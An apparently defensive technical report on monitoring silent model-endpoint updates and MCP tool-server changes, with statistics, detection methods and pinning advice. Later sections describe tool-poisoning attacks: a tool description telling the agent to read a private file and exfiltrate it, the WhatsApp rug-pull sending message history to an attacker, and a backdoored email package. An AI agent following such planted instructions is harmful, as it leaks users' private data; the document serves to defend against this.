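where *n* is the number of different tokens seen and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are the averages for token *i* at the two dates. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.4, −1.6 and −2.5 in May, and −0.5, −1.4 and −2.8 in June. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S = 0.2.

Because log probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, an S of 0.2 does not by itself show a change. The program therefore runs a permutation test. It pools the responses from both dates, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recomputes S. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.012.

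A single-letter prompt can reveal a change in how a model handles refunds because fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, which changes the output for almost any prompt. The paper compared 16 prompts, and the longest did only slightly better than "x".

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 altered versions of each open model, some of them barely different from the original. They made these versions by fine-tuning the model on between 1 and 512 examples, deleting some of its weights, or adding random noise. They used five models with up to 8 billion weights, which gave 290 variants. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a comparison with a changed model than to one with an unchanged model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

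Log probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. It could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, which fine-tunes a small add-on instead of the full weights. In one small model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary fine-tuning step.

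At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, but each comparison in the benchmark used ten requests per side, so at that price the monitor needs several hours of new data to detect a change.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues designed B3IT for these endpoints, and it needs only the output text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

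Low temperature makes these prompts extremely sensitive. If two tokens have exactly equal scores, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. Now suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. The formula for turning scores into probabilities gives the favored token a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.01/T)):

| Temperature T | Favored token before the update | Favored token after it |
|---|---|---|
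| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

The shop would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice the difference at a temperature of 1, but only a handful at 0.001, because there an output that used to vary has become constant.

Low temperature has the opposite effect on an ordinary prompt, where one token clearly leads. The leader appears every time before the update and every time after it, so the test sees nothing. Chauvin and colleagues prove that this contrast is general. With only two candidate tokens, their signal-to-noise ratio simplifies to

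p(1 − p) · d² / T²

where *p* is the probability of one token and *d* measures how strongly the update changes the gap between the two scores. In a tie, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. When one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero.

Scores with unlimited precision should almost never tie exactly, but computers round them, and varying server load changes them slightly. To find border inputs, the program sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It found at least one on 102 of 131 endpoints. The search can fail even for a widely used model. An earlier search found 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint, but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock after almost 15,000 requests.

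The program then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. At each later check, it takes three new samples. The simplest version raises an alarm if a token appears in one set but not the other.

For *k* tied tokens, *n₁* reference samples and *n₂* new samples, the probability of a false alarm on one input is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

With two tied tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the chance of a false alarm is 2 × (1/2)⁵⁰ + 2 × (1/2)³. The first term is practically zero. The second is 0.25, the chance that all three new samples are the same token, which the program would wrongly report as a change. An hourly check on one input would raise about six false alarms a day.

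Raising an alarm whenever any one of five inputs looks different would increase the false-alarm rate to 76%. If the program raises an alarm only when each of the five inputs gives three identical answers in the same check, the rate is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, provided the inputs vary independently. A real update often collapses most border inputs to a single answer at once, so this requirement reduces sensitivity only slightly. In the experiments, the researchers used a more flexible version. They measured how far each input's new answers were from its reference, averaged the result over five inputs, and compared the average with a threshold.

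The B3IT tests covered nine models and used a wider range of alterations than the earlier paper, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

| Test setting | Method | AUC | Cost of a year at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper: 5 models | Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 2025 paper: 5 models | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| 2025 paper: 5 models | Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
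| 2026 paper: 9 models | B3IT | 0.9 | $2.2 |
| 2026 paper: 9 models | Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.61 | about $2.2 |
| 2026 paper: 9 models | Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

The prices aren't exactly comparable either, because the $2.2 covers 15 requests an hour, enough for a complete check, while the $0.14 covers only one. Per request, the two methods cost about the same. Chauvin's group also built the benchmark on which both of its methods did well, and the benchmark's models are small.

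### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor that runs often must limit its false alarms, because an hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 a year. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but delay the detection of real changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this trade-off to change-point detection, a branch of statistics that dates from the 1950s.

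Stability Monitor, which Leshin and colleagues described in March 2026, deals with the problem by combining the results of successive checks. Each check sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers. It then computes the energy distance between old and new answers, which is twice the average distance between an old answer and a new one, minus the average distance among the old answers and the average distance among the new ones. Random splits of the answers again give a p-value.

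The monitor then converts the p-values into e-values. An e-value averages at most 1 if nothing has changed, and tends to be larger if something has. One standard conversion is e = 1 / (2√p), which turns a p-value of 0.04 into an e-value of 2.5, weak evidence of a change. If four checks in a row give 0.04, the e-values multiply to 39. If the checks are independent and the endpoint hasn't changed, the probability that the running product ever reaches 39 is at most 1 in 39, however long the monitor runs. The paper doesn't state which conversion or alarm threshold it uses, so its false-alarm rate is hard to judge.

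In the laboratory, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took far longer to detect than the other changes, triggering an alarm only after 18 checks. A method that evaluated each check separately might never have detected it.

Unlike the methods that need fewer requests, Stability Monitor uses the same prompts for every endpoint and compares each check with a fixed baseline. B3IT may have to search for new border inputs after each change. The fixed baseline should help detect a gradual rollout, in which outputs change little from one day to the next but substantially over a month. Stability Monitor needs more than 50 times as many requests per check as B3IT.

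### How often endpoints change

The largest set of field data comes from log probability tracking. The researchers queried 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months of 2025. They compared neighboring windows of 24 responses and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens became about 2.7 times more or less likely, so small shifts went unreported.

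The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. The host Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. The 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes.

OpenAI's record is encouraging, but the 19 endpoints add up to only 6.9 years of observation. Even with no changes in that time, the true rate could be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year at the 95% confidence level. The monitor also reported a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so the same model can have a different history of changes depending on which company sells it.

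None of the 37 has been confirmed. The researchers wrote to several providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Some may be trivial. On one endpoint the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Two others also appeared on a paid version of the same endpoint, so the number of separate events may be nearer 35.

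B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the earlier figure. The two rates are not directly comparable, because B3IT tested different endpoints and its rule picked up smaller shifts. Eight changes are also too few for a reliable annual rate. One matched a changelog entry from the host Together AI, which had redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model. Two more may reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model at other hosts, but that is a guess based on timing.

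In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues had instead tested whether hosts served Meta's Llama models as published. Eleven of 31 endpoints didn't match Meta's weights at either of two common precisions. Some differed from the original as much as another company's model would have. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says the company did not see the results before publication.

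There is less evidence about pinned names for closed models. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same eight-run experiment on `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` in May and June 2026. The effect under study averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation. A fault in the experiment's software could also produce eight exact zeros, though the paper reports checking the protocol and the model name. It does not report any confirmation of an update from OpenAI.

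### Alarms that don't matter and changes that raise none

This kind of monitor detects differences in output, many of which are harmless to an agent. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints on a programming test (R² = 0.392). A change could therefore trigger an alarm while the refund agent still settles every refund correctly. To check whether it does, the shop has to run tests on real refund tasks.

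The alarm also doesn't identify the cause. New weights, a new graphics processor and a changed system prompt can all shift the same probabilities. Only the provider knows which it was, and the replies described above suggest that customers can't rely on getting an answer. Parasail was an exception, as it confirmed to Leshin and colleagues that it had switched hardware.

A monitor that detects no change may still have missed a relevant one. The letter "x" will not set off a safety filter for biology or hacking, so a monitor that sends only "x" would have missed the invisible safeguards that Anthropic launched with Fable 5. It could also miss changes in how a provider handles tool definitions, because its probe contains none. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a case of selective drift, in which one measure of bias halved under a pinned Claude model name while a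 closely related one stayed exactly the same.

Faults that affect only some requests are hard to see as well. If a provider sends a fraction π of requests to a different model, the outputs follow the mixture

(1 − π) P + π P′

where P′ is the other model's distribution. At the peak of Anthropic's 2025 routing error, π was 16% for Sonnet 4. An average over many requests would then move by only 16% of the full difference. To push S above the field study's threshold of 1.0, the misrouted requests would have needed log probabilities more than 6 units away from normal on average, which means tokens about 500 times more or less likely. A more sensitive threshold would help, at the price of more false alarms.

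### Endpoints that block or recognize the probes

The cheapest methods depend on features that providers can withdraw. In 2025, only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. On September 24 of that year, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made one-token probes impossible there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own endpoint. B3IT is hard to use on models that reason before they answer, because the first token is hidden if the provider hides the reasoning. B3IT also needs a temperature near zero, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature.

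Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offer a way around these obstacles. They ask a model to pick a number, letter or color from a short list, because models pick some options more often than others and the pattern differs between models. An audit consists of five such questions, each asked 50 times at a temperature of 1. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each question with a stored reference, and a formula then combines the five p-values so that a large difference on one question can decide the result.

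The method was designed to check resellers, which have an incentive to substitute a cheaper model. Tests covered 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit of GPT-6 Sol cost 3.5 cents, after a one-time 69 cents for the reference.

The shop could use the same questions to compare its endpoint with itself over time, at about $13 a year for one check a day. But Miao and colleagues tested complete substitutions, so the method's sensitivity to a small update of the same model is unknown. They also found that changing the system prompt or a sampling setting can trigger a detection even when the model stays the same.

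A dishonest provider could recognize the probes and treat them specially. For example, a reseller could easily spot the same one-letter prompt arriving every hour from the same account, then send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that had only failed to announce an update. But Ristea and Mavroudis point out that no probe can expose a provider that has tuned its new system to give the old answers to that probe. Testers can make their probes harder to recognize by mixing them with normal traffic and sending them from several accounts and locations.

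Attestation is the more secure solution. The provider runs the model inside protected hardware that signs each response together with a record of the exact weights and software. Any change would alter the record, so the customer wouldn't need statistical tests to detect it. But the provider has to cooperate, and Ristea and Mavroudis say that the systems needed to manage the signing keys don't yet exist for AI services.

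Deliberate evasion of detection is mainly a concern with cheap resellers. A large developer that replaces its serving software has little reason to hide how the change affects responses to a test prompt such as the letter "x".

### Choosing a monitor

The choice depends mostly on what the endpoint allows.

| Method | What the endpoint must allow | Requests per check | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
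| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities, very short outputs | 1, compared over a window | Hourly checks of open models and older OpenAI models |
| B3IT | Temperature near zero, visible first token | 15 | Hourly or daily checks where log probabilities are missing |
| Stability Monitor | Ordinary text output | 800 | Slow drift, comparisons between hosts |
| Multiple-choice questions (Miao and colleagues) | Ordinary text output | 250 | Resellers, models with a fixed temperature |
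| Model Equality Testing | Ordinary text output | About 250 longer answers | Checking a host against published weights, or testing on one's own prompts |

An operator who uses a popular open model may not need to build a detection tool. Project VAIL publishes the results of Stability Monitor on a website called Stability Arena, with a history of changes for each endpoint and comparisons between hosts.

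The shop can easily afford to monitor the refund agent, but its engineers have limited attention, which frequent false alarms would soon exhaust. It could run a cheap check every hour and alert someone only when a difference lasts for a day. B3IT's field study required four days on each side of a change, which is sensible for research but too slow for an agent that pays out money.

The shop should send the probes from the same account and region as the agent, because providers sometimes serve different configurations to different customers. A weekly comparison on a few dozen old refund requests, including the system prompt and tool definitions, would also help. Gao and colleagues designed their test so that users could run it on their own tasks. These requests are longer and cost more than the letter "x", but unlike it, they pass through the same filters and tool handling as real requests.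 When either check raises a lasting alarm, the shop can save the date and outputs for later debugging and run its regression suite immediately.

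## How often tool servers change

A shop can't detect changes to the order software firm's server by monitoring its own model endpoint. A switch from dollars to cents on that server could do as much damage as a new model. How often servers change depends on whether one counts changes to the registry entry, the tool definitions or the code behind them. A server can also stop responding.

Most of the evidence concerns servers' entries in the official MCP registry, because the registry keeps old versions that anyone can compare. About one entry in eight changes within a month, and most don't change in three months. The few studies that compared tool definitions found a lot of change in the packages they examined, but they don't give a rate for servers in general.

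### What the registry shows

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Kraishan compared consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one, and found that 51.1% had changed the description, the software packages to install, or the address of any remotely hosted copy.

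Kraishan classes 40.6% of the 8,900 servers as having changed silently, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Every rewritten description counts, even a corrected typo. About nine in ten of these servers (3,242) had changed their description.

That description also summarizes the server as a whole, in at most 100 characters, and is not the text that guides an agent's tool calls. The registry has no field for tool definitions, so none of the 72,606 records contains one. The order software firm could rewrite the description of `issue_refund` without changing its registry entry.

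A change of address is potentially more serious. The census found 370 servers that had kept their name but moved their remote endpoint to a different host. An attacker who took over an entry would leave the same trace as a firm that changed its hosting company, and Kraishan calls these moves the closest observable analogue of a rug pull. But the census doesn't show that any of them was malicious, and Kraishan is confident that most were routine migrations.

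Moving a server also doesn't necessarily redirect an agent that is already running. If the shop's harness stored the old URL, it keeps calling the old host. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports three servers that had moved to new URLs and returned authentication errors at the old ones. The shop would notice such errors quickly.

Servers with a silent change had about three times the odds of a high-severity warning from Kraishan's code scanner. That is only a weak reason to distrust a server that changes often. When Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's warnings by hand, 56% were correct. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the amount of code, and in a separate analysis, more code raised the odds of a warning.

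### Why a daily rate misleads

The census compares versions regardless of when they came out, so it gives no monthly rate. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, gives one based on 120 copies of the same registry, which were taken between April 30 and July 28, 2026, and cover 19,099 servers. Bharti hashed each entry and each description, then followed the servers present on a given day.

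Within 30 days, 11.9% of registry entries had changed in some way. The figure was fairly stable across three separate 30-day periods, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The description changed in only 3.3% of entries. Over 89 days, 19.1% of entries changed, but that estimate is based on the registry's early months, when it was much smaller.

A simpler calculation would have given a very different answer. On the median day, 1.465% of entries changed. Compounding that rate over 30 days gives

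1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 0.358

or 35.8%, three times the measured share. The formula assumes that a server that changed yesterday is no more likely than any other to change today. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 servers change every day. If chance picks a new 15 each day, about 36% of the servers will have changed after a month. If the same 15 change every day, only 1.5% will have.

The registry lies between these extremes. Bharti had at least ten comparisons for each of 18,748 servers. Three quarters of them never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Someone who extrapolates from one day's changes will therefore greatly overestimate how much of last month's audit is out of date.

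New servers change the most. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their first appearance and found that the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. This fits the census, where the median server that changed at all did so on day zero. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. That would be true for someone who installs a server on its launch day, but not for a company that picks one published six months ago.

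### Half of some servers, a fifth of all

One study reports change in half of servers and the other in an eighth, mostly because they use different denominators. The 4,547 changed servers in the census are 51% of those with several versions but only 21% of all servers. The census could not compare versions for the 59% of servers that had published only once. In *agent surface change*, API Evangelist (2026), a website about programming interfaces, reports a similar share, 59.5%, from its own count of 20,359 registry servers.

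| What changed | Servers counted | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, packages or address | 8,900 with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% | Kraishan |
| Description, packages or address | All 21,643 | Up to 11 months | 21.0% | Kraishan |
| Description | All 21,643 | Up to 11 months | 15.0% | Kraishan |
| Host of the remote endpoint | All 21,643 | Up to 11 months | 1.7% | Kraishan |
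| Any part of the entry | Those present at the start | 30 days | 11.9% | Bharti |
| Any part of the entry | Those present at the start | 89 days | 19.1% | Bharti |
| Description | Those present at the start | 30 days | 3.3% | Bharti |

The periods and fields still differ, so the remaining figures shouldn't match exactly. Many servers in the census were also only weeks old, so they'd had little time to change.

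The owner of a remote server can alter its tools without publishing anything in the registry, so neither study shows that a server with an unchanged entry is itself unchanged. Remote servers are also becoming more common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 16,548 servers on July 14 and 24,135 on August 22. Over those 39 days, the share available only as remote services rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, making them the largest group. For an operator who uses a remote server, the registry's change rate is at best a minimum estimate of how often that server changes.

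### Changes in the tools themselves

Researchers have to run the servers to see what agents receive. For *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) installed 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and requested the tool list from each. Across 565 pairs of successive releases, they found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's input schema had changed and 807 in which only its title or description had changed. The releases also added 907 tools.

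Those figures average about 3.5 changed definitions per update, but the rate varied widely between groups of servers. The official reference servers changed about one definition every three updates, while the popular third-party servers changed about eight per update. One third-party server, which automates mobile devices, added two arguments to 37 of its tools. The study doesn't claim to give a rate for all servers, and it can't, because it covered 39 packages chosen partly for their popularity.

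Strict pinning can create a lot of work. An operator who used all 39 packages and had a person approve every changed definition would have faced 2,004 approval requests over those releases, plus 907 for new tools. People who get that many requests may stop reading them. The refund agent's two tools would produce far fewer.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers more servers over their whole history, using 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm, a large public package library. By the latest version, the publishers had modified 32.5% of their original tools and removed another 22.1%, a total of 54.6%. The most common change was rewriting a tool's description, followed by adding a new tool.

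The 54.6% isn't a yearly rate, because some servers had a longer history than others. It also leaves out servers that no longer ran, since Liu and colleagues kept only the 515 of their 1,461 downloaded packages that they could still deploy. Nobody has yet published a history of live tool lists across the registry. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides 284,845 tool records, but only from a single snapshot. The team plans to keep successive versions in future releases.

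Even a complete history of tool definitions would miss changes in the code behind them. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents several such changes in ordinary releases. In version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, a call could alter data in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refused the same call. The change fixed a bug, so an operator who returned to the older version would have restored the bug without seeing any difference in the tool's definition.

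When an agent asked GitHub's server to create a repository and gave only a name, version 1.3.0 made the repository public and version 1.4.0 made it private. The tool's definition changed, but the old call remained valid. Pinning a tool to one version doesn't rule out unexpected changes in behavior either. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 pinned tools changed their responses within eleven weeks.

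### Servers that stop answering

Estimates of how many servers disappear vary even more widely, mainly because researchers looked for servers in different places. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. They blame the drop on failed deployments after incompatible updates, but inferred this from error codes. A "bad request" error could also mean that the server had started to expect a different kind of request.

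*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports much faster losses among servers found on the open internet. Of 464 that responded in one round of tests, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later. Many were evidently temporary deployments on shared hosting platforms, which a business would be unlikely to choose knowingly for tasks such as processing refunds.

Wang and colleagues' random sample from the official registry is a better guide to listed servers. They contacted 1,000 remote endpoints on October 24, 2026, and again on November 24, and the number they couldn't reach rose from 40 to 119. Much of this apparent decline came from a single host, whose failing encrypted connections accounted for 47 of the 119. The registry is also a poor record of which servers work. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers that run on the user's own machine, and only 48.8% started without credentials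 or repairs.

All these samples include hobby projects and abandoned experiments. A firm that sells order software has more reason than a hobbyist to keep its server running. But Wang and colleagues sent no credentials, and Ameur and colleagues left out servers that need real ones, so their data provide little evidence about commercial servers that require a login.

The study by Wang and colleagues was mainly about the protocol's revision of July 28, 2026. The revision removed the handshake that opened a connection, so a program that supports only the new version can't connect to a server that supports only the old one. The researchers sent each endpoint one old-style request and one new-style request. In November, they could determine which versions 549 endpoints supported, and 400 of those (73%) responded only to the old-style request.

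Few endpoints added support for the new request style in the month between the two tests. Of the 422 that answered only the old style in October and could still be classified in November, 27 had added the new one. Sixteen of those shared a domain, so one operator probably made most of the changes at once. Seventeen of the 27 had returned a login error to the new-style request in October, so they may already have supported it. Excluding all endpoints that returned this error leaves 10 of 386, or 2.6%.

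None of the 422 had dropped the old style, so the shop is unlikely to lose its connection if the order software firm adopts the revision. A harness update that removes support for the old handshake is a greater danger, because it would have cut off nearly three quarters of the endpoints that could be classified. The shop should check the harness's changelog for this before updating.

### What changed tools did to agents

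Liu and colleagues also measured how well agents worked after their tools changed. They wrote 201 tasks for 123 servers and ran twelve models on the tasks. Many old server versions no longer worked, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 simulate the changes by rewriting the servers' code in up to five rounds, and told it to keep existing functions intact. Another model then scored each agent's work from 1 to 10.

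| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The three strongest models had almost the same scores at first, but Opus's score fell much less than the other two when the servers changed. Testing only on the original servers would not have revealed that difference. The weakest models' scores barely changed, probably because they failed most tasks from the start.

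Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 points, rewriting a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. These are rough estimates, because when a server had changed in several ways, the researchers divided the effect equally among the kinds of change. Still, rewriting descriptions had a larger effect here than in the one-tool tasks of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, probably because the tasks here offered an average of 26 tools.

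The agents rarely failed by calling a tool in the wrong format. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched by city and got every train. The revised description suggested looking up station codes first, so the agent searched only one pair of stations and missed the trains between other stations. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although every call was valid.

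The paper's evidence from real updates is less convincing. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 50 real servers, all three models did better after the updates. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the result as confirmation that changes cause declines. A plausible explanation for the higher scores is that the researchers had written the tasks around the current tools, and agents do worse on any version that the tasks don't fit.

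The shop's system prompt and refund skill are also written for a particular set of tools, whereas the benchmark's agents had no such instructions. If the order software firm renamed or split `issue_refund`, the refund agent would receive the new definition with a skill written for the old one, so the effect could be larger than in the benchmark.

### When to check again

Operators can't count on publishers to announce changes. API Evangelist notes that a publisher can mark a whole registry listing as deprecated but can't give an end date, name a replacement in a structured way, or deprecate a single tool. Only about 1.5% of servers ever use the deprecated status. Operators therefore have to look for changes themselves, and those who depend on hundreds of servers have to decide which to check first.

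A few servers produce most of the changes, but re-auditing only those would have missed most of the servers that later rewrote their descriptions. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days and checked what re-auditing the top 5% would have caught afterwards. It would have caught only about 20% of the already listed servers that later rewrote their descriptions, or about 10% when servers that joined the registry after the ranking are included.

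Past changes help predict new ones. In Bharti's data, servers that had rewritten their description in the first half of the period had a 13.8% chance of doing so again in the second half, against 2.8% for the others. But only about 5% of servers had an earlier rewrite on record. Among 1,000 servers, about seven of the 50 with a record would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would change. Checking only those 50 would therefore catch about seven of the 34 changes, or one in five.

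Bharti recommends comparing hashes instead, with a new review whenever the text differs from the version last reviewed, and also reviewing every server at fixed intervals. For a registry of about 19,000 servers, hash differences would trigger 39 reviews a day. Reviewing every server weekly would add about 2,700 a day, and doing so monthly would add about 630. Bharti has an interest in the subject because he runs a commercial scanning service, but readers can check the main result with the released data.

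Of the scanner's 18,543 verdicts, 747 referred to descriptions that were no longer current. About half of those descriptions were already out of date when the scanner read them, because it was using an old copy of the registry. Auditors should therefore fetch a fresh copy before each review and store the hash of the exact text reviewed.

The refund agent has only two tools, so the shop doesn't need to rank anything. Its harness can compare both definitions with the approved ones every time it fetches them, which takes very little computation. The shop would use the periodic sweep to find changes that don't alter the definitions. The sweep could call `get_order` on a known test order and compare the record with a saved one. For `issue_refund`, it would need a test account where no real money moves, and it should check the amount paid as well as the success message.

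Weekly checks are reasonable while a server is new, and monthly checks may be enough later for tools that only look things up. It makes sense to check tools that spend money more often, even if their server has rarely changed. An organization with hundreds of tools would do better to prioritize checks by the damage a change could cause than by the number of past changes.

One failed check doesn't mean a server has gone for good. In Bharti's panel, 885 servers were missing from the registry at some point, but only 133 were missing at the end. In 12 of the 778 recorded returns, the server came back with a different description. The shop should retry after a failure and compare the hashes again before it lets the agent resume.

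## Approving tools and noticing when they change

When the shop first connects its agent to the order software firm's server, an engineer reads the definitions of `get_order` and `issue_refund` and approves them. The approval covers only that text, but the server can return a new description under the same name at the next `tools/list` request, and the harness will put it in the prompt.

The shop can catch this by comparing each definition with the approved one. To catch a change in the code behind an unchanged definition, it has to call the tool and compare the responses. Both checks together still miss some changes, such as when a tool keeps doing its job correctly but also starts copying data to an outsider.

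### Why one approval isn't enough

Programs that connect to MCP servers typically ask the user to approve the tools once, on first connection. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that nothing in the base protocol stops a server from changing a tool's description afterwards. Bhatt and colleagues trace the problem to how these programs store approvals. The programs often save only the tool's name and don't check the full definition again before later calls. If the name stays the same, the user isn't asked to approve the changed tool.

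A new definition can do harm because the model tends to follow instructions in it. In Willison's example, a tool called `add` takes two numbers and an extra text argument, `sidenote`. The tool's description includes an instruction to read a private file and put the contents in `sidenote`. The tool sends the contents to an outside server and then returns the correct sum, so the user sees nothing wrong. The server providing the tool could offer a harmless `add` on the day of approval and introduce the extra argument a week later.

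### What the protocol requires, and what clients do

The current MCP specification allows a server's tools to change at any time. Change notices, called `list_changed`, are optional and go only to clients that have subscribed. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) also lets a server decline part of a subscription by leaving it out of its acknowledgment, so a client that doesn't read the acknowledgment could wait for notices that never come. If the connection breaks, the client has to subscribe again.

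The notice doesn't identify the tool that changed or describe the change, so the client has to fetch the whole list again and work out what changed.

The Model Context Protocol specification neither requires nor advises clients to ask for consent again when a tool's definition changes. It does advise them to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and to show users the inputs of a call. The project's security group is still considering the question. Its charter lists changes after approval as a topic and leaves open whether they are "versioning, re-approval, or security events".

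Clients react to a notice in different ways. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's official Python software, a client that receives one calls `tools/list` again and sees the new tools. A user of the coding product Cursor reports in *MCP*, a feature request on its forum, that Cursor's command-line agent ignores the notice until the session restarts. Vaughan (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that OpenAI's Codex CLI can skip `tools/list` on new connections for as long as the server has declared the list fresh.

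A client protects the operator by comparing new tool descriptions with the approved ones before putting them in the prompt. Without that check, a client that fetches the new list quickly puts a malicious description in the prompt sooner, while one that ignores the change notice keeps the approved text until the restart. The shop's engineers can find out whether their harness makes the comparison by running a small test server, approving its only tool, and then changing the tool's description.

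### Two attacks that came after the approval

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on April 7, 2025, demonstrates such an attack. The user's agent was connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to a second server controlled by the attacker. At first, the attacker's server offered only a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user had approved that tool, the server gave it a new description on a later launch, with instructions to send the user's message history to the attacker's phone number through the trusted server's messaging tool. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the agent could read the messages and sent them in a new message.

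The agent never had to call the trivia tool, because having the tool's description in the prompt alongside the WhatsApp tools was enough to affect it. The shop therefore has to check the tool definitions from every server its agent uses, including servers that don't handle money.

Invariant Labs staged that attack to show it was possible, but an attack through the package postmark-mcp affected real users. The package let agents send email through the service Postmark. According to Koi Security, which discovered the attack, someone copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server and published it on npm under the same name. Fifteen versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that secretly copied every outgoing email to the attacker.

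That version came out on September 17, 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), and the developer later deleted the package from npm. The public vulnerability record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from September 26, so for at least nine days users could install the malicious version without a warning there. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports that the copied emails could include password reset links and invoices, and that the package was downloaded more than 1,643 times. The number of organizations that lost data is unknown, since some downloads were presumably of the earlier, clean versions.

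The two attacks call for different defenses. Invariant Labs' server changed a description, which a comparison of definitions would reveal. The line in postmark-mcp was in the program's code, so the definitions probably stayed the same and their hashes would have matched. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have protected users only until they chose to update. Checking the publisher before installing the package would have been better, because Postmark did not publish it.

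### Pinning a tool definition

An operator can pin a definition even when the server is out of reach:

1. Fetch the tool list with the agent's own credentials, because a server may offer different tools to different accounts.
2. Normalize each definition by sorting its keys and removing the spaces and line breaks between them, which have no meaning in this format. Leave the wording of the descriptions exactly as it is.
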